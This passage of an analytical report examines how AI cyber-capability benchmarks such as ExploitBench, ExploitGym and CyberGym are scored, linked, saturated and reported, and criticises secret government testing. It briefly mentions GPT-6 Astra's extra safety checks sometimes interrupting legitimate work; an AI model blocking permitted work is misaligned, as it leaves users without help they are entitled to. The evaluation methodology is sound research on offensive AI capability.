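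Repeating failed runs can also distort a score. Dawson and Wood planned five runs per model on each task, but they kept the valid original runs when they ran a task again, so the actual number ranged from one to ten. They argue that the unequal numbers do not bias the comparison because each model's score is a share of its own runs, but tasks with more runs still carry more weight in that score. Claude Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks where it succeeded at least once, and five to nine on each of the seven where it never did. Weighting all tasks equally lowers its score from 53.8% to 45.0%. It remains first, but Qwen 3.7 Plus falls from fourth place to sixth, behind Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

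### Linking tests through shared models

If two models took different tests, a third model that took both can connect them. Item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who sit different exams, does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task at the same time. CAISI uses its simplest form, the Rasch model. A model with ability θᵢ solves a task of difficulty δⱼ with probability:

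pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A program estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the known results. If two tests have no model or task in common, adding ten to every ability and difficulty in one of them changes no prediction, so their scales can't be compared. A model used to link the tests also needs the same harness and budget in both. Otherwise, the effect of the different setup is mixed into the comparison between the scales.

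CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point difference corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and Opus 4.6 at 999 across five fields, including security. The 261-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has 10^(261/400), or about 4.5, times the odds of Opus 4.6. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time.

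For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used ExploitBench, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CTF-Archive Diamond (a set of 285 difficult CTF tasks) to fit a separate security scale. It concluded that GLM-5.2's security skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

The Rasch model assumes that a single ability explains success on every task. CAISI's own results show some strain on this assumption:

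| | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |

Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is many times the standard error. GPT-5.5's lead on the CTF tasks is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance, but Mythos Preview clearly doesn't have the same large lead there. A single security score that averages the two tests hides this difference and depends on how much weight each test gets.

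The assumption matters most for models with few results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated the model's position from ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider interval for this reason. The interval reflects the small number of tasks, but does not account for whether a model good at exploiting a browser engine is equally good at CTF puzzles. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the CTF tasks (32%) after running only some of them. It marks the figure as an estimate, and other papers that quote it should do the same.

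Another assumption is that, for a model of given ability, success on one task does not affect the chance of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. A benchmark that includes several flaws from one repository would violate it, for the same reason that it needs clustered intervals.

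*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a model's fitted "ability" may also reflect the quality of its harness and tools, and a task's fitted "difficulty" may also reflect a strict grader or the models' familiarity with the task. A puzzle will look easy if its solution is in every model's training data.

More flexible versions of the method give each task its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different abilities if they fail on different tasks. The Rasch model avoids this when every model takes every task, but it then ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does. In *CWE-bench* (2026), all the agents made four attempts at each of 250 defensive tasks, and the fitted abilities followed the order of the mean success rates. The method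 was still useful because it showed that the top four agents had overlapping intervals and that 66 tasks were too hard for even the strongest agent to solve half the time.

AI evaluations also compare far fewer models than school exams compare students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The fitting methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's overall scale uses 35 models, so small differences on it deserve caution.

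### Linking tests through human time

Tests with no models in common can still be linked if researchers know how long people need for each task. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which an agent succeeds with a chosen probability. The usual approach is to fit a curve in which success falls as the human time t rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β log₂ t))

The horizon for probability q is the value of t at which the curve equals q:

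log₂ t = [α − ln(q / (1 − q))] / β

This is close to the Rasch model, with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites evidence that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which would let researchers convert one into the other. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times from model performance and includes Cybench among its tests.

The choice of q has a large effect. If β is 1 and an agent's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is only 23 minutes. Recent studies of security tasks used different thresholds, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied partly on a different kind of human time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*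 uses its private set of short tasks:

| Study | Threshold | Token limit | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | – | 6 minutes (best models, mid-2025) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | 2 million | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months, late 2024 to February 2026 |

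The horizons cannot be ranked against each other, but the doubling times are fairly close, possibly in part because some errors change the horizons without changing the doubling time. If a study's human times are all half what they should be, every horizon is halved and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones does change the doubling time.

Human task times are uncertain. Cybench records how long the first team took, which is the fastest time rather than a typical one. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) accepted that this may have made the estimated horizons too short, and also listed running each model only once per task as a limitation. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

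A horizon also becomes unreliable once models solve the longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its figures for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on the limit, and their upper bounds are very uncertain.

### Targets with many flaws

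All the methods so far need a fixed list of tasks that an agent solves fully, partly or not at all. A real penetration test has no such list, because the tester has to find as many flaws as possible and nobody knows how many there are. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for targets without a fixed task list, with code and answers in a public repository called EthiBench. Most of them work at Ethiack, a penetration-testing company, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers judge penetration-testing products.

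The protocol scores an agent's report in four steps:

1. Experts list the known flaws in the target.
2. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with each listed flaw and marks every plausible match.
3. A program picks the largest possible set of one-to-one matches. If finding 1 could be flaw A or B and finding 2 could only be A, it assigns finding 1 to B and finding 2 to A, and the agent gets credit for both.
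4. Findings with no plausible match count as false positives. Those that had a match but lost it to another finding count as duplicates.

Precision is the share of findings that are correct, leaving out duplicates, and recall is the share of listed flaws that the agent found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. The F0.5 score gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

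A finding that matches nothing on the experts' list may be a real flaw that they missed. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend that experts regularly review these findings, add the real ones to the list and rescore every agent. This means each score is valid only for one version of the list. The experts also refined the original list over several rounds of experiments, so it may favour flaws that the agents in those experiments tend to find.

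One study tested nine combinations of harness and model, three times each, on three web applications with a total of 108 listed flaws. One application was a task from the XBOW set. It has a single flag, but experts listed 20 flaws in it.

For open-ended targets, extra attempts can lower a score. Suppose one run finds 20 of 60 flaws with five false positives, and three runs together find 30 with 25 false positives. The F1 score rises from 0.47 to 0.52, but F0.5 falls from 0.63 to 0.54. The harness PentAGI, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had a lower F0.5 score for three runs combined than its average for a single run. Strix, another harness, nearly doubled its recall with the same model over three runs and had the highest combined F0.5 score.

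The language model that matches findings to flaws seems accurate, but the check was small. Conde and colleagues compared several models' judgements with those of experts on 50 findings, and the model they chose made about one mistake. The 25 correct findings all referred to different flaws, so the check provides little evidence of how well the system recognises duplicates.

To compare two agents, they recommend Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference could be due to chance, together with Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical variation between runs. PentAGI's F1 score with Sonnet was 12 points higher than Strix's, with a p-value of 0.058 and a d of 2.2. They argue that the large d shows an important difference that the p-value alone would not show. But d should not count as separate evidence, because both numbers come from the same six averages. With three runs per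 agent, d is also very imprecise. Adding runs would not show how the agents compare on other applications.

Some conditions still differed between the systems. PentAGI produced a single written report, which language models had to split into separate findings before scoring, and Claude Code received extra instructions about its role and output. Conde and colleagues say their results are not a definitive ranking.

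### The least a report must state

The field still has no settled standard for reporting tests of agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes these tests because they raise additional questions about reliability, harness design and isolation. It refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, whose practices are voluntary.

For another team to compare its results with a published score, the report needs at least these details:

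- the exact version of the tasks, how many the agents attempted, and which ones the researchers left out
- the exact model and settings, the harness and its version, and the type of access, including any safeguards that were off
- the budget, what it counts, and how many attempts reached it
- the success rule and the version of the grader or answer list
- the number of attempts per task and how the score combines them
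- the number of runs planned, blocked, failed, repeated and excluded, with the rule for each
- the method behind each interval, and whether it keeps related tasks together

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers much of this in about two pages. It names the harness, states that system-level safeguards were off for the American models, and says that its token budget counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%.

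The most useful addition is a table with one row per attempt, showing the task, its repository or competition, the agent system, the result and the resources used. Readers could then calculate any of the success measures, pair the results with their own, cluster them and fit a scale. For the two OpenAI models, the table would replace the range of 28.6 to 40 with an exact value. Owners of private tests can also publish this table if they replace the task names with labels that stay the same across reports.

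## Effects on progress and on the public record

Researchers can use a published evaluation to compare scores, build new tests from its tasks, run its agent as a baseline and follow how models improve over time. Private results support some of these uses, but other researchers usually have to trust the owner's account.

### Reuse of open materials

CyberGym drew on OSS-Fuzz and ARVO, two earlier sources of bugs in open-source software, and became the main source for the 520 ExploitGym tasks that involve ordinary programs. For each flaw taken from CyberGym, Wang and colleagues started with a container, an input that triggers the flaw and the developers' fix. They still had to rebuild every program, because OSS-Fuzz adds checks that stop a program at its first memory error, which would prevent any exploit. They also repaired builds that failed because of missing packages or outdated tools.

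Google keeps its V8 fuzzing inputs private, so ExploitGym recovered inputs for its V8 tasks from the tests published with each fix and from bug reports that people had filed. It collected 403 candidates and kept 185.

Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the project ran for about three months before the paper appeared. Schiller, one of the lead authors, had already begun a prototype in Germany when a member of the CyberGym team gave a talk at his institute. The two groups found that they were planning the same test and decided to work together. Reusing CyberGym probably saved them a lot of work, but nobody has measured how long ExploitGym would have taken without it.

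Open records also let outsiders recalculate results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests in one index. Epoch AI used the published ExploitBench runs to calculate average scores per attempt, which the best-of-three figures in the ExploitBench paper do not give. Mythos Preview is missing from those runs, so Epoch AI copied the model's score from the benchmark's website. It read AISI's results off published charts and could not confirm how XBOW had run a private web test.

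Mistakes can spread through the same chain. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. If the same share of ExploitGym's 520 program tasks had this fault, it would affect about 26 of them, while the two best models are 37 tasks apart. The triggering input should help an agent that gets a vague description, but ExploitGym's judge also relies on the description to decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw. This effect is plausible but undocumented.

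ExploitGym may have added a slight bias towards Claude models. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs for flaws that came without them, then checked the inputs by hand. This part of the test presumably leaves out flaws that Opus 4.6 could not trigger, and any later test built from ExploitGym would inherit that selection.

Reusing a baseline carries similar risks. Five papers in Happe and Cito's review use PentestGPT as a baseline, and its scores depend on the person operating it. Copying an old score carries over the effect of that person's mistakes, and running PentestGPT again introduces a different operator. The five papers' results are therefore less comparable than they appear.

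### How quickly tests stop separating models

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026. These are the highest scores listed on four public tests, from LLM Stats, a score-tracking site, and from OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra:

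| Test | Published | Highest listed score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 2024 | 100% | Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym | 2025 | 83.1% (June 2026) | Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench | 2026 | 100% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | 2026 | 42.4% | GPT-6 Astra |

ExploitBench remained useful for less than half a year. Only ExploitGym still leaves much room for higher scores, though less than its current score suggests. Its developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of its flaws allow an agent to run code. If 65% of the tasks are solvable, GPT-6 Astra has already solved about two-thirds of those.

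The rise in ExploitGym scores is also partly due to a change in test conditions. Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks with two hours per task, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with no time limit. OpenAI says the models are fast enough that removing a six-hour limit made little difference, but readers cannot infer from this what GPT-6 Astra would have scored with two hours per task.

CyberGym shows that a test can stop being useful for comparing models well before scores reach 100%. LLM Stats listed GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, 1.3 points behind Mythos Preview. With one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, that gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. On ExploitGym, both models solved the same 91 tasks, Mythos Preview alone solved 66 more, and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29 more. McNemar's test gives χ² = 37²/95 ≈ 14.4, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. ExploitGym, the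 harder test, clearly separates the two agent systems, although they used different harnesses and judges.

All seven CyberGym scores on the site came from the models' own developers, including 68.7% for GLM-5.1. CyberFactory gave the newer GLM 5.2 one hour per task and measured 43.3%. A reader who charted the two figures together would wrongly conclude that the GLM models had become much worse.

Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at security work. Epoch AI attributes this partly to early comparisons on saturated tests, where both models scored near the maximum, and partly to results from an older version of Mythos Preview. After adding ExploitBench and ExploitGym to its index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

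Models can also score similarly on one test and very differently on another. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching bugs, the first nine models in November were within six points, even though the cost per test ranged from $0.05 to $5.11. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 75.2%, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5. On ExploitBench in July, Kimi K3 had scored less than half as much as leading American models. Patching and exploitation are different skills, so both results may be right, but a government or company that looked at only one test would judge Kimi K3 very differently depending on which test it chose.

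Some claims of saturation go further than the evidence. The co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells automated attack testing, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public security benchmark within four weeks and that these tests were "useless" by late 2025. Armadin had used extra training and human expertise. An ordinary model still scored far below the maximum on some of these tests at the time. In CAIBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of the Cybench tasks in one attempt each. Training agents on public tests may also shorten the tests' useful life for everyone else.

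### Replacing a test without losing the series

When a test saturates, its owner usually replaces it or makes it harder, and the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. One example is OpenAI's CTF test, a selection of tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Epoch AI found results on one version for o3 and earlier models, and on a reworked version for GPT-5 and later models. No model has results on both, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in score from o3 to GPT-5 came from the new version. Epoch AI treats the versions as separate tests and uses other benchmarks to compare models across them.

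Running some of the same models on both tests would preserve the series. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws of June to August 2026. These are the 20 flaws that an outside vendor had attached to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, which in fact belongs to the original test:

| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
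| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

One simple way to link two tests is to calculate how much harder the new one is on the scale of log-odds, as the Rasch model does:

d = ln[p_old / (1 − p_old)] − ln[p_new / (1 − p_new)]

For GPT-5.6 Sol, d = 1.30 − (−2.84) = 4.14. If the same shift applied to GPT-6 Astra, its 39.0% on the new test would correspond to about 98% on the original, close to its actual score of 100%. But a perfect score has no finite log-odds, so GPT-6 Astra cannot provide a second estimate of d, and the link between the two tests depends entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol.

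The link is also uncertain for that model. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to the limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits, which would reduce d to 3.34. The new test counts only code execution, which some of the new flaws may not allow, while the original gives credit for 16 capabilities.

A better handover from an old test to its replacement would run several models with middling scores on both tests, using the same harness, budget and scoring rule. The owner has to make this comparison before the old test saturates, because afterwards the best models' scores no longer help measure the difference in difficulty. At least one model should be open-weight so that it is still available for the next replacement.

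Private tests can also track progress over time. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, has results from several developers, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that they are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Irregular later reported a rise from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. This record of progress is useful, but readers have to trust Irregular that the results are comparable.

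### The delay before public confirmation

Anthropic gave selected organisations the April version of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a convenient starting date for measuring how long a generally available model took to match it. On a copy of Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench leaderboard, the April version's best score is 69%, with coaching. LLM Stats listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78% in June. OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose debut Forlini (2026) dates to 9 July, 93 days after the April release. The delay was about two months if Fable 5 counts and three if it does not.

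This estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the developers' own scores are comparable with those on the leaderboard, and that a model counts as generally available even if the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one on sale. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI's ExploitGym figures for Fable 5 come from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, so Fable 5's ExploitBench score may too. Access to Fable 5 was also interrupted, since Axios mentions its return in July.

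When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit on ExploitGym, and the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model had used any tools. An ordinary customer who repeated these tests with the default filters would therefore have confirmed nothing about the model's skill, no matter when the model was released.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag suggests that the wait for confirmation is longer if it has to come from a model that anyone can download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, which suggests a delay of up to seven months. But those ranges are private, so someone still has to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a public test such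 as ExploitBench to complete the confirmation.

Even then, a matching score would not confirm the April result itself. The estimate also comes from one unusually large jump, so it should not serve as a general rule.

### Who can take part

Access rules and costs limit who can measure the strongest models. A group without trusted access would have recorded zero for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. One pass of GPT-5.5 through all 898 tasks costs about $31,000, based on the mean cost that Wang and colleagues report.

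Such studies depend on help from developers, who therefore take part in evaluating their own models. Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models the paper compares. Wang and colleagues state that the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access and helped run some experiments. Involving rival companies offers some protection against bias, since each has a reason to object to a design that favours another.

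A developer's help with an evaluation can still influence which questions get answered. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both often ran out of time on ExploitGym, but the researchers tried the longer, six-hour limit only with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the two models whose experiments Anthropic had helped with. They give cost as the reason for testing so few models. The paper therefore shows that extra time helped Mythos Preview, but not whether it would have helped GPT-5.5 as much. There is no sign that Anthropic asked for this selection, and the gap would be a concern even if everyone had acted in good faith.

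A study's independence depends on more than who paid for it. Accepting credits, as ExploitBench did, is a smaller concern than having a developer run its own model. Authors should say who chose the tasks, ran each model and graded the results, and whether the developer could delay or stop publication. They should also say which experiments they dropped for lack of access or money. Otherwise readers won't know about these gaps, because a model that no outside researcher could afford to test does not appear in the results.

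### Decisions based on results outsiders cannot check

Developers already make important decisions using private evidence. OpenAI concluded under its own safety rules that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level, citing ExploitBench, ExploitGym and assessments in which experts saw the model break into well-protected browsers through previously unknown flaws. The released model refuses to write exploits, and extra safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Customers cannot see the expert assessments behind these restrictions.

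Outside evidence can sometimes test part of such a claim. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found support for the exploitation claim in public benchmarks. To test the claim about finding flaws, it counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The cause of that increase is not documented. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

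Governments have gone further in relying on tests that outsiders cannot see. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The voluntary framework was due by 1 August.

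The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd argued in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure models.

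Publication did not stop completely. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment did not name. ExploitBench is public, so other teams can test Kimi K3. However, they cannot check the American average without knowing which models it includes, so they cannot verify the gap between the two scores, which was the main finding reported.

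The White House finished its AI framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers state-of-the-art private models that pose a risk to national security, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. If so, the government uses secret tests on the models that outsiders are least able to examine.

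Later attempts to learn more mostly failed. In late August, an NSA official described the agency's part in the programme but did not name the companies that had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

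Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records total 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. One of the three legal exemptions cited for withholding the framework covers classified information. This is hard to reconcile with what a White House official had told Axios in August, when he or she defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government does not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

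It is therefore documented that the process exists, that a few large companies saw the rules early, and that the public has not seen them. The effects on competition are only plausible so far. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer models that look "government-approved", but there is no public evidence yet that customers have switched for this reason. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the secret benchmark. Classification protects the tasks from contamination, but it would also hide any faults like those researchers have found in public tests, such as vague descriptions and unsolvable tasks.

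The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. However, they are sponsored by the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they would be checking. The government could also publish the number of tasks, the budget, the scoring rule and the rate of faulty tasks without revealing any task. Outsiders could then judge how much confidence a result deserves, although they still could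 not repeat the tests.
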